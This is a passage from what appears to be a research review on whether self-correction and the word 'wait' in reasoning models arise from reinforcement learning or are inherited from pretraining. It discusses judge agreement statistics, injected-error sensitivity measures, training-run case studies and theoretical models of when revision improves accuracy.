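A judge's measured reliability can vary between audits. The same 7-billion-parameter judge scored κ = 0.19, 0.30 and 0.64 on three human audits. Revisions were rare in the first audit, which lowers κ, and a statistic less sensitive to rarity gave 0.79. Revisions were common in the second, and the low κ there reflected real errors, since the judge missed about 73% of them.

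Some studies report only how well judges agree with one another. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses three small models to label every sentence and takes the majority label. Agreement between the models was κ = 0.72, and they disagreed most about whether admitting an error was a self-correction or a change of strategy. Models that share a bias can agree on a wrong label, so measuring their agreement can't replace comparing their labels with human ones.

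### A three-condition "aha" event

The instruments so far describe single traces and can't show whether a behaviour is new. The definition of an "aha" event that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro use can, because it compares one checkpoint, k, with every earlier checkpoint, i, on the same problem. In symbols, its three conditions are:

1. Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ for every i before k
2. Pᵢ(shift) < δ₂ for every i before k
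3. Pₖ(correct | shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃

Pₖ(correct | shift) is the accuracy of the solutions that contain a shift. Each threshold δ defaults to 0.125, and the probabilities come from eight solutions sampled for each problem at each checkpoint.

Eight solutions per checkpoint is a small sample. Accuracy moves in steps of 0.125, so the first two conditions, as written, require no correct solutions and no shifts at any earlier checkpoint. A problem that the model has a 5% chance of solving passes the first condition at one checkpoint 66% of the time, but at ten in a row less than 2% of the time. One lucky solution rules the problem out for the rest of training, so late events are harder to register than early ones. Zero correct out of eight is also weak evidence on its own, since a problem with a 10% success rate produces that result 43% of the time. With 100 samples per checkpoint, the 5%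 problem would nearly always stay below the threshold, as it should.

The third condition needs samples even more, because only some solutions contain a shift. If three of eight solutions are right and two of those three are the only ones with shifts, the gain is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, but it is based on only two solutions. To guard against chance results, the researchers resample the traces 2,000 times and require the gain to stay above zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If no solution has a shift, there is no event. There is also no event if all eight have one, because the two probabilities are then equal, so a model that had learned to reconsider every time would fail this condition even if reconsidering worked very well.

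The judge's mistakes also affect which shifts meet the definition, and the third condition is a correlation. A model may change approach mainly when a solution is already going badly, so a useful shift could still look harmful.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran three detectors on the same small model's mathematics traces. Cue words alone flagged 1.2% of traces, the judge 0.3% and the full definition 0.08%. The flagged traces were less accurate than the rest by 4, 14 and 28 percentage points respectively. Part of the last gap comes from the definition itself, which selects problems the model had almost never solved. The ordering is more trustworthy than the levels, because the paper's main results give 2.2% for the judge with the same model, subject and temperature.

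### Injecting errors

Kou and colleagues sidestep judges by creating the error themselves. They take the opening steps of a correct solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error in it. The model continues both versions, and a program checks whether a revision marker appears within two sentences. The share of flawed openings followed by a marker is the hit rate (HR), and the share of correct openings followed by one is the false-alarm rate (FA). A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate, so the two have to be read together:

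d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The sensitivity, d′, is zero when markers are equally likely after errors and correct steps, and it grows as they become more likely after errors than after correct steps. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model writes markers overall, and is positive when it writes them sparingly and negative when it writes them freely.

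For the OLMo-3 base model and the word "wait" alone, HR was 47.1% and FA was 19.9%. The corresponding z values are −0.07 and −0.85, so

d′ = −0.07 − (−0.85) ≈ 0.77

c = −½ (−0.07 − 0.85) = 0.46

At the end of the zero-RL run, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, which give d′ = 1.29 and c = 0.01. "Wait" had become a better signal of errors, and the model also used it more freely, but simply counting the word can't separate these two changes.

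Even the better signal is weak evidence of an error in ordinary text, where most steps are correct. If one step in 20 contains an error and the final rates apply, a "wait" follows an error only about 13% of the time, because the other 19 steps can each trigger a false alarm.

The test needs many problems because each opening contributes only a yes or a no. A hit rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 flawed openings and about 2 with 500. Small samples also produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite, so the researchers apply a standard correction that moves extreme rates towards 50%. They have to repeat the whole test at each checkpoint to follow a change through training, and the confidence intervals still apply only to a single training run.

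This method measures whether a model signals an error, not whether it corrects it. A model can write "wait" after an error and then carry on with the wrong number. The errors are also arithmetic slips that someone else inserted, and a model may find these easier or harder to notice than its own. The choice of markers affects this measure too, since counting any revision marker, including "but" and "however", lowers the base model's d′ from 0.77 to 0.57.

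*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) uses a related design that doesn't depend on marker words. It inserts a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and has a judge decide whether the continuation explicitly identifies the claim as wrong. The judge agreed perfectly with a hand-labelled set, and a second judging gave κ = 0.84. The study measures how often models flag wrong claims but not how often they flag correct ones, so this rate alone can't distinguish a model that notices errors from one that objects to everything. Each experiment uses 30 tasks, all of them tasks on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted. The rates are therefore suited to comparing conditions, not to estimating how often models correct themselves in general.

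## Studies of models before and during training

Most base models that researchers have checked already reflect a little before reinforcement learning. In the few training runs where researchers measured reflection along the way, it mostly grew gradually. Use of the word "wait" develops separately, and models usually learn it from their training data. Reinforcement learning can then make the word more frequent, leave its frequency unchanged or eliminate it.

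### Reflection in base models

Within days of DeepSeek's January 2025 report, several teams announced that they had reproduced the "aha moment" by applying zero-RL to models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at what such models write before the first training update, which they call epoch 0. They gave base models from several families 500 questions from MATH and sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 responses per model. They then searched for phrases that human readers had confirmed as signs of reflection, such as "recheck" and "let's try again", leaving out "wait" because it did not reliably signal reflection.

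Qwen2.5 models, the starting point for most open replications of R1-Zero, used these phrases most. DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math models used them too, but Llama-3.1-8B used none. The most common phrases differed between families, and the researchers suspect that they come from each family's pretraining data.

Much of this reflection was useless. Liu and colleagues found that reflection in responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes confirmed a right answer or fixed a wrong one, but sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one (x = 12 became x = 4) or repeated itself without ever reaching an answer. They call these failures "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer.

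That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a single response that goes in circles can add dozens of phrases to the wrong-answer total. The model was also usually wrong anyway. The group's next paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that with the same kind of prompt the model solves only 33.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems drawn from MATH. Even if reflection had no effect, about two-thirds of it would appear in wrong responses.

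The second paper also tested the model that mattered most, R1-Zero's own base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's own template, and cross-checked a keyword search against a language model's judgement to count reflections. They found "a decent amount" of reflection. In one response, the base model writes "Aha!" when it spots a useful trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it breaks off mid-sentence with "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a formula for the number of entries in the first n rows,

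(n + 1)! / (2! × (n − 1)!) = n(n + 1)/2

which is right, and gives 120 for the 15 rows in the question.

The two excerpts show that DeepSeek-V3-Base could write both "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's training did not introduce either word. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, because a model can be able to write a word but rarely use it. Neither excerpt shows the model correcting a wrong answer.

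Liu and colleagues also ran the finished R1-Zero on the same questions. Its responses included reflection more often than its base model's did, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

A similar pattern appears in models that answer questions about images. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other teams trained from it using GRPO. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each question in MathVision, a benchmark of illustrated mathematics problems, and searched them for phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". The middle two columns below cover responses with such phrases, and the frequencies appear to be percentages of responses.

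| Model | Frequency of reflective phrases | Accuracy when they appear | Overall accuracy on MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before GRPO | 6.07 | 20.17% | 24.87% |
| VLAA-Thinker, after GRPO | 6.59 | 18.98% | 26.61% |
| MM-EUREKA, after GRPO | 11.98 | 18.68% | 28.36% |

The researchers conclude that the "aha moment" may be a mirage. The table shows only that the phrases existed before GRPO and that models with more of them did not necessarily improve more. It can't show that reflection is useless, since the models may reflect mainly on hard questions.

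### Recovering from errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study by Essential AI, examines models at an earlier stage, when they are only partly pretrained. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a problem with some flawed working, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The flawed working was either a correct solution into which the researchers had planted errors or the model's own failed attempt. The problems covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

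In one example, the researchers gave a partly trained 32-billion-parameter model a short program that reverses the order of two words and asked which input would produce a certain output. The model answered with the output itself. When the researchers added "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and correctly gave the two words in the opposite order.

Six datasets and 40 checkpoints gave 240 combinations. The models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of them, and from their own error at least once in 154. Requiring only one recovery is a very weak test, since one of the planted-error datasets has 9,070 items. The researchers also count every right answer as reflection, even if the response never mentions a mistake, so a model that ignored the flawed working and solved the problem afresh would be counted as reflecting.

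The trend over pretraining is better evidence. Accuracy on these tests rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Part of that rise must come from general improvement at solving problems, but the models also explicitly acknowledged errors more often as pretraining went on, and those acknowledgements accounted for a larger share of the recoveries. The classifier that detected the acknowledgements tended to produce false negatives rather than false positives.

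The figures for a model's own errors come from a harder test. The researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, which left as few as 41 questions in one dataset. A low success rate on these questions is weak evidence of how often a model would fix an ordinary mistake.

The researchers supplied the "Wait," so the study measures what a model can do when prompted to reconsider, not whether it would stop by itself. OLMo-2 had some ability to recover from errors, but Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7-billion-parameter base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that the versions with further training, including reinforcement learning, almost never write it.

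### Where "wait" comes from

The most thorough study of the word "wait" is *Inherited, Not Invented*, in which Kou and colleagues measured 120 models and traced many of them back through their training. Their main test uses 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. All nine base models wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. In 17 of the 18 runs, the trained model also stayed below that rate, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points.

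Some of the models they measured, with the values before and after the training named:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B | zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B | zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
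| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Two rows share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project to reproduce R1-Zero, trained it by zero-RL, and the resulting model wrote "wait" four times in 2,379,766 tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base on traces from R1, and that model writes "wait" more than three times per thousand tokens. The two models are nearly equal in accuracy. The projects used different data and methods, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the results make it hard to treat "wait" as a necessary part of learning to reason.

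Part of the accuracy gains comes from learning to follow the prompt, since Qwen2.5-32B starts at 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template and at 35.8% with another. After some early runs scored badly, Kou and colleagues decided to exclude released models that reached less than half their published accuracy or left too many responses unfinished in the team's own test. Including those models barely changes the proportion, from 17 out of 18 runs to 22 out of 23.

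OLMo-3 is the most useful case because the Allen Institute released checkpoints from every stage. The word "wait" appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout ordinary pretraining, then 4.03 times after mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. The rate was about 5 in the finished base model and rose to 12.7 in the zero-RL run. Someone who had seen only that run could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning was creating the habit.

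For 14 of the other models, developers started with a base model that did not use the word and fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. Thirteen of the 14 came to use the word. The exception is the NVIDIA model that prefers "perhaps".

General-Reasoner is the exception among the zero-RL runs. Its base, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, often in real attempts at correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The effect persisted when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, although the rate fell to as low as 0.14. The same recipe produced a rate of only 0.04 in the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run from Qwen3-4B-Base briefly reached 0.08 and ended at 0.03.

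They suggest that "wait" was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data. That is plausible, and "absent" here means "very rare". If a model writes "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, the word would appear about 230 times in a training run that generated 100 million tokens. Reinforcement learning could then make it more frequent if the solutions containing it happened to score well. So a training run can make a very rare habit common enough to notice, though this happened in only one of 18 cases.

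The other 17 models may still correct themselves without using the word, since these results concern only its origin and don't measure how much the models revise. Kou and colleagues checked three of their own GRPO runs for substitutes such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". They found that the sentence openers on their list had become almost entirely "however", which often has nothing to do with reflection.

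### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

When a base model already uses "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on the word's frequency depends on the training recipe. The released zero-RL recipes for OLMo-3 and Xiaomi's MiMo both increased it. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own GRPO variant, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times for the released run at the same step. With a small penalty, the rate hardly changed across all responses and rose slightly across finished ones, so they called that result undetermined.

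Reinforcement learning seems to have less left to change when it follows fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3 7B Think, which was trained in that order, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5, and in the 32-billion-parameter version it fell from 4.5 to 4.2.

Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not normally write "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in 3,066,514 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

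"Wait" still fell to 0.0003 times its earlier rate when the researchers raised the response limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and looked only at finished responses. They repeated the experiment because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the original limit and received no reward, which could have made "wait" rarer by discouraging long responses. A parallel model that began sentences with "Next," instead of "wait" ended with almost the same accuracy, 66.6% against 68.2%, so the improvement did not depend on "wait".

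However, the seeded "Wait," may never have had a function, since the solutions were already correct and the word just opened a sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show what GRPO would do to a "wait" that regularly led the model to check its work and fix errors.

In OLMo-3, by contrast, the inherited word "wait" became a better signal of errors during zero-RL, as measured by the injected-error test. Revision markers as a whole also improved. Their sensitivity d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09, while false alarms rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. Kou and colleagues had predicted before the main run that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, and they report that this prediction failed. In the models fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, sensitivity changed much less, from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

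This is the best evidence in these studies that reinforcement learning can improve a skill related to self-correction, even where it did not introduce the word. The skill is noticing an arithmetic error and pointing it out, but not correcting it.

Not all of the extra uses of "wait" were useful. Kou and colleagues compared traces of roughly similar length in which the OLMo-3 base model, a checkpoint at step 700 and the final model all solved the same problem. "Wait" appears 10, 16 and 36 times, respectively. The base model uses it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final model also puts it before values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1."). The final model also uses the word more often on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (17.1 times per 1,000 tokens) than on AIME 2024 (7.4), so the word's frequency does not simply rise with difficulty.

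Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," after a correct step to test whether the word itself causes revision, but they call the result inconclusive. According to their judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes "wait" unprompted, revised the step 36.2 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,". This would fit the OLMo-2 results, where a model responded usefully to a word it seldom produced. However, human labels showed that the judge missed most revisions in this test, and an automatic check meant to replace the judge was wrong nine times out of ten.

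### Gradual or sudden?

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked directly for a sudden change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program generates the puzzles, so each has a single answer that is easy to check. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and over the first 1,000 steps responses grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to 2,000.

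Xie and colleagues found that their model was already reflecting, verifying and exploring alternatives by step 10 of training. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over the first 1,800 steps. They conclude that there was probably no sudden "aha moment".

The reflection seen at step 10 probably came from the starting model. The main run began from an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned to explain its work, and with a batch size of eight it had seen at most about 80 puzzles by then. The researchers report that a base model and an instruction-tuned one had almost identical curves for accuracy, reward and response length, but that comparison doesn't cover reflective words. The smooth curves for those words are more useful evidence, though longer responses may explain part of the rise.

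*Logic-RL* also gives a reason to be careful about counting different words together. Responses with "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than responses without them, while those with "recheck" earned lower rewards. The researchers suspect that "recheck" appears when the model is unsure of its answer.

A sudden change can also have an ordinary cause. In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format received 0.1, and an unreadable answer received 0. Response length fell at first and then rose sharply, a pattern that other teams had taken as a sign of the "aha moment".

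Liu and colleagues explain the curve by the order in which the model learned to collect rewards. Until step 88, it mostly learned to finish within the limit and use the right format, which eliminated long, rambling failures. After that, it got more reward by trying more combinations, so responses grew again. The model already retried before training began, but retrying increased its reward more after step 88.

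In a second run, on mathematics problems, they found that response length fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose, while the number of reflective phrases did not follow the same pattern. The result is preliminary because that run was still in progress when they published. If it holds up, the point where responses start to lengthen doesn't show when reflection starts.

The clearest record of how the use of "wait" changed comes from the OLMo-3 zero-RL run, where Kou and colleagues measured the word's rate per token at nine points. The rate was 1.24 times the base model's at step 200 and 1.58 times at step 400. It peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900 and fell to 12.4 in the released model. The rise looks gradual, but some checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart, so the measurements could have missed a jump between them.

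The spelling changed more abruptly. The form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, made up 88.9% of uses at the start and 37.5% by the end, with most of the change between steps 1,000 and 1,900. A model's wording can therefore shift quickly for reasons with no obvious connection to how well it reasons, and a spike in a single word such as "wait" may be one of these shifts.

SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of zero-RL runs on a range of open base models, and Open-Reasoner-Zero both tracked reflection during training and described it as emerging. But Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of "wait" in the finished models they retested. In the Mistral model from SimpleRL-Zoo, the few real uses are all "But wait!" after the final answer, where it can't help with the reasoning. These findings may be compatible, because the original projects also counted other words. According to Kou and colleagues, SimpleRL-Zoo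 also found that keyword counts and a judge's assessment of behaviour diverged during training, so a rise in one is poor evidence of a rise in the other. The retests cover only the start and end of each run, so they can't show when any change happened.

### Self-verification at a trillion parameters

All of these runs used much smaller models than DeepSeek's, so reflection may emerge only at a larger scale. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Ring-Zero*. Their team, from Renmin University of China, the Chinese company Ant Group and other institutions, applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 63 billion for each token. After the first stage of training, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. They report that it "spontaneously" learned to verify its own work and developed other habits, such as numbering its steps and trying several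 approaches.

The evidence for self-verification is an example in which the model calculates how much liquid a partly full horizontal cylindrical tank holds and correctly gets 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet. It then compares this with a standard formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an integral and finds that everything agrees, which makes this confirmatory reflection rather than self-correction.

Kou and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues do not say how often the base model checked its answers. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the habit appeared during training or only became more common.

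Parts of *Ring-Zero* suggest that the model inherited its strategies from pretraining. The model sometimes swears, jokes or writes things like "I might have a brain fart here", and the researchers suspect that it picked this up from internet forums in its pretraining data. They also write that reinforcement learning builds on knowledge from pretraining and cannot go fundamentally beyond it. This seems to conflict with their statement that the model discovered its strategies "from scratch", although a model could combine what it learned in pretraining in a new way.

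The team needed a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification from a 104-billion-parameter model, but not from the trillion-parameter model. This could mean that scale helps a model discover self-checking during training, or that the larger base model already checked its work often enough for an ordinary reward to reinforce the behavior. Counting checks in both base models would be an easy first step toward separating these explanations.

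Tang and colleagues also measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They infer that the model first discovered new ways to solve problems and then became more consistent. The early rise is evidence that training did more than make existing successes more frequent, though some of it might come from the model learning to present answers in the required format. The measure counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them, so it does not show that self-verification was one of the new methods.

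The timing is also unclear, since they give no curve for self-verification. They doubled the maximum response length every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens up to 64,000, so any jump in self-verification would have been hard to separate from the effect of the longer limit. Between stages, they also restarted from the base model and fine-tuned it on the trained model's shortest correct solutions, with repeated checks removed, so the final model's behavior partly reflects that editing.

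### Closed models

These studies depend on the base model, the intermediate checkpoints and the training data, and outsiders usually have none of these for closed models. The use of "wait" in a closed model's reasoning could have come from pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning on another model's traces, and reinforcement learning could have made it more frequent or, as with General-Reasoner, increased it from almost nothing. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened by looking at the finished model. Having its published weights is not enough either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b writes "wait" 0.4 to 0.8 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the reasoning effort the user requests, but OpenAI has not released its base model.

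The test is also getting harder to run on open models. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues measured already write "wait" about one to two times per 1,000 tokens. As developers add more reasoning text to pretraining data, fewer new base models will lack this behavior.

Even with every checkpoint available, the evidence has gaps. The OLMo-3 comparison shows that "wait" appeared during mid-training, but not which documents introduced it, and much else changed at that stage, including accuracy, which rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. Reasoning traces are the likely source, but proving it would require training two copies of a model, one with the traces and one without, and then applying the same reinforcement learning to both. Experiments that prime small models with examples of reflection come closest to this. Most of the published histories also cover only a single training run, and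 the largest models that Kou and colleagues studied have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3-Base. The developers of closed models have the checkpoints to find out where their own models' habits came from, and some of the necessary tests, such as counting markers in the base model's output, would take little effort.

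## Why rewarding right answers can increase revision: theory and training experiments

In some training runs, models began to revise more, although the reward contained no term for revision. In others, the word "wait" disappeared while accuracy rose. Both outcomes are possible because revision can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, and how often it does each varies by model and question.

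### When revision pays

Suppose a model reaches a first answer and may then revise it once. Five probabilities determine whether this helps:

- p: the first answer is right
- h: the model revises a wrong answer
- f: the model revises a right answer
- c: a revised wrong answer becomes right
- b: a revised right answer becomes wrong

Revision repairs a share (1 − p)hc of all answers and spoils a share pfb, so accuracy changes by

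gain = (1 − p)hc − pfb

Suppose h = 0.5, c = 0.4, f = 0.1 and b = 0.5. On questions where p = 0.4, revision raises accuracy by 0.12 − 0.02, or 10 percentage points. At p = 0.8 the change is 0.04 − 0.04, so accuracy stays the same. At p = 0.95 accuracy falls by almost 4 points, so the same habit that helps on hard questions does damage on easy ones.

Whether revision helps depends heavily on how well the model tells wrong answers from right ones. If the model in this example revised both kinds half the time (h = f = 0.5), revision would break even at p = c/(b + c) ≈ 0.44 instead of 0.8. Judging answers better can also matter more than repairing them better. In the SCoRe experiments of Kumar and colleagues, most of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

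Training can favour revision even when traces with revisions score lower than traces without them. At p = 0.4, the model in the example revises 34% of its answers, and 41% of those end up right, compared with 55% of the answers it leaves alone. Revision raises overall accuracy by 10 points, but this comparison makes it look harmful because the model mostly revises answers that were wrong to begin with. The studies that found lower accuracy in reflective responses have the same problem.

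Averaged over many samples, reinforcement learning raises the probability of revising at a given point in a trace if revising from that point succeeds more often than stopping there. After a wrong answer, revising succeeds 40% of the time and stopping never does. After a right answer, revising succeeds half the time and stopping always does. Training should therefore raise h and lower f, provided that something in the model's internal state distinguishes the two cases.

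### Learning to answer and learning to judge

Zhao and colleagues build their Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis on this distinction. They describe a reasoning model as alternating between two policies. A sampling policy generates some working and a candidate answer, then a decision policy either stops or tries again. Both policies describe the same token-predicting network, but separating them makes it possible to study how training affects each.

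The probability of a whole trace is the probability of every attempt in it multiplied by the probability of every decision. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In a simplified version of GRPO, the gradient for one trace is then

A × (Σ ∇ log π_sample + Σ ∇ log π_decision)

where A is the trace's advantage, its score relative to the other solutions in its group. If the model gets a wrong answer, tries again and succeeds, the positive advantage reinforces the decision to try again as well as the successful attempt. If it stops at a wrong answer, the negative advantage discourages stopping there. Zhao and colleagues call this balanced attribution.

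The penalty for drifting from the reference model, they argue, instead adds a term for every token, so an attempt of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms and a decision contributes one. The penalty therefore holds the sampling policy close to the reference and leaves the decision policy fairly free to follow the reward. They liken imitation to this penalty without any reward. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a whole transcript, most of which is solution text. It gives no separate signal about whether trying again was the right decision, so the model can learn to write "Let me recheck" without learning when a recheck is needed.

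The paper's account of the reward is convincing, but its contrast with imitation is less so. By the paper's theorem, the reward doesn't separate decisions from solutions either, since both get the same A. Unlike fine-tuning on good transcripts, training with the reward does provide negative examples, so a trace that stops at a wrong answer counts against stopping. The imbalance in the penalty also depends on treating a whole attempt as one action. If each token is counted as an action, a decision and a line of algebra incur the same kind of penalty. Some training recipes omit the penalty entirely.

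To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on transcripts with reflection. They then gave each model 100 problems of each of several sizes. These are some of the accuracies:

| Digits | Before training | Fine-tuned with reflection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
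| 3 × 5 | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

They also estimated p, h and f from the models' outputs, using phrases such as "I made a mistake" to find the decisions. If every retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance p of success, and the model can retry any number of times, its final accuracy is

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf − (1 − p)h)

For the model trained by reinforcement learning, p fell from about 80% on the easiest problems to below 20% on the hardest, but h stayed between about 40% and 60%, and f stayed close to zero. With p = 0.2, h = 0.5 and f = 0, the formula gives 33%, close to the 34% measured on the largest problems. For the fine-tuned model, h fell towards zero on the harder problems, so its final answers were no better than its first.

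This formula has a simple link to the break-even condition. A fresh attempt turns a wrong answer right with probability p and a right answer wrong with probability 1 − p. Substituting these for c and b gives

gain = p(1 − p)(h − f)

The gain is positive whenever h exceeds f, so even a model that can only start over benefits from revision if it retries wrong answers more often than right ones.

The experiment is good evidence that the two models differ in judgement, at least in multiplication, but weaker evidence that the gradient theory explains why. The fine-tuned model's first attempts also deteriorated faster, which accounts for some of the gap. Reinforcement learning also lets a model practise on its own mistakes, while fine-tuning gives it a fixed set of mistakes written in advance. Kumar and colleagues had already blamed that difference for the failure of fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues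 found that adding corrections to fine-tuning data did not make models better at fixing wrong answers, which fits both explanations. Varying the strength of the drift penalty and measuring h each time would test the gradient theory more directly.

### When reflection beats starting again

If a retry is only a fresh attempt, keeping the failed one in the trace has little value. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) argue that a model benefits from having its earlier failures in context when reflection finds the earliest mistake.

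They treat a solution as a path of up to n steps with at most W options at each step. Suppose there are 20 steps, two options at each, and a model that chooses correctly half the time. A single attempt then succeeds about once in a million. Ruling out a wrong first step eliminates half of all possible solutions, while ruling out one complete wrong solution still leaves about a million others.

The theory makes four main assumptions:

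- At every point on a correct path, the model gives a correct next step a probability of at least γ.
- After each failure, reflection flags one step as wrong. Once the same earliest mistake has occurred in m failed attempts, reflection flags it with probability at least r.
- Each flag reduces the odds of choosing that step again by a factor of e^η.
- The model does not resume work from a step it has already rejected.

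Under these assumptions, and with a single correct path, Wolf and colleagues prove that the model finds the solution with probability at least 1 − δ within about

nWm + (nW / rη) log(1/γ) + (1/r²) log(1/δ)

attempts, ignoring some logarithmic factors. The proof works by counting. A trace can leave the correct path at no more than nW places, and each wrong turn needs only a limited number of flags before the model practically stops taking it. The number of attempts therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of independent samples needed can grow exponentially.

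In the 20-step example, if γ, r and η are all 0.5 and m is 0, the constants from the proof imply that about 5,200 attempts are enough for a 90% chance of success. Independent sampling would need about 2.4 million. The bound covers the worst case, so 5,200 is not an estimate of what a real model would need. The bound is useful because it grows slowly as solutions get longer.

The advantage disappears if reflection flags only mistakes in the second half of a solution. The probability of a correct first step can then stay unchanged for 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 in the example. Flagging an error up to Δ steps late multiplies the main term in the training required by roughly W^Δ. Occasionally flagging a correct step is less serious, because the training required grows only in proportion to how often it happens. In this theory, confirmatory reflection on a wrong answer can do harm beyond using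 extra tokens, because approving a wrong step makes the model more likely to take it again.

Tests on real models partly support the theory. Wolf and colleagues gave Qwen-3-4B-Instruct arithmetic chains and equation solutions, each with one planted error, and asked it to find the earliest wrong step. It sometimes named the exact step and sometimes a later one. A small model can therefore locate early errors when prompted to look for them, which is easier than noticing an error unprompted.

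They also cut reasoning traces on AIME 2025 problems at regular intervals and sampled 100 final answers from each cut to estimate the chance of success from that point. The traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In successful traces, the chance generally rose, but unevenly. Most changes between one explicit self-correction and the next were small, some were negative and a few were large, which suggests that few self-corrections help much.

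The assumption that models don't return to rejected steps often fails. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model returned to an approach it had already rejected in 83% of its failed traces, compared with 52% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 44% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Random sampling lowered these figures to 48%, 38% and 28%. All three models learned by distillation, so the results describe how models search but can't show what reinforcement learning adds.

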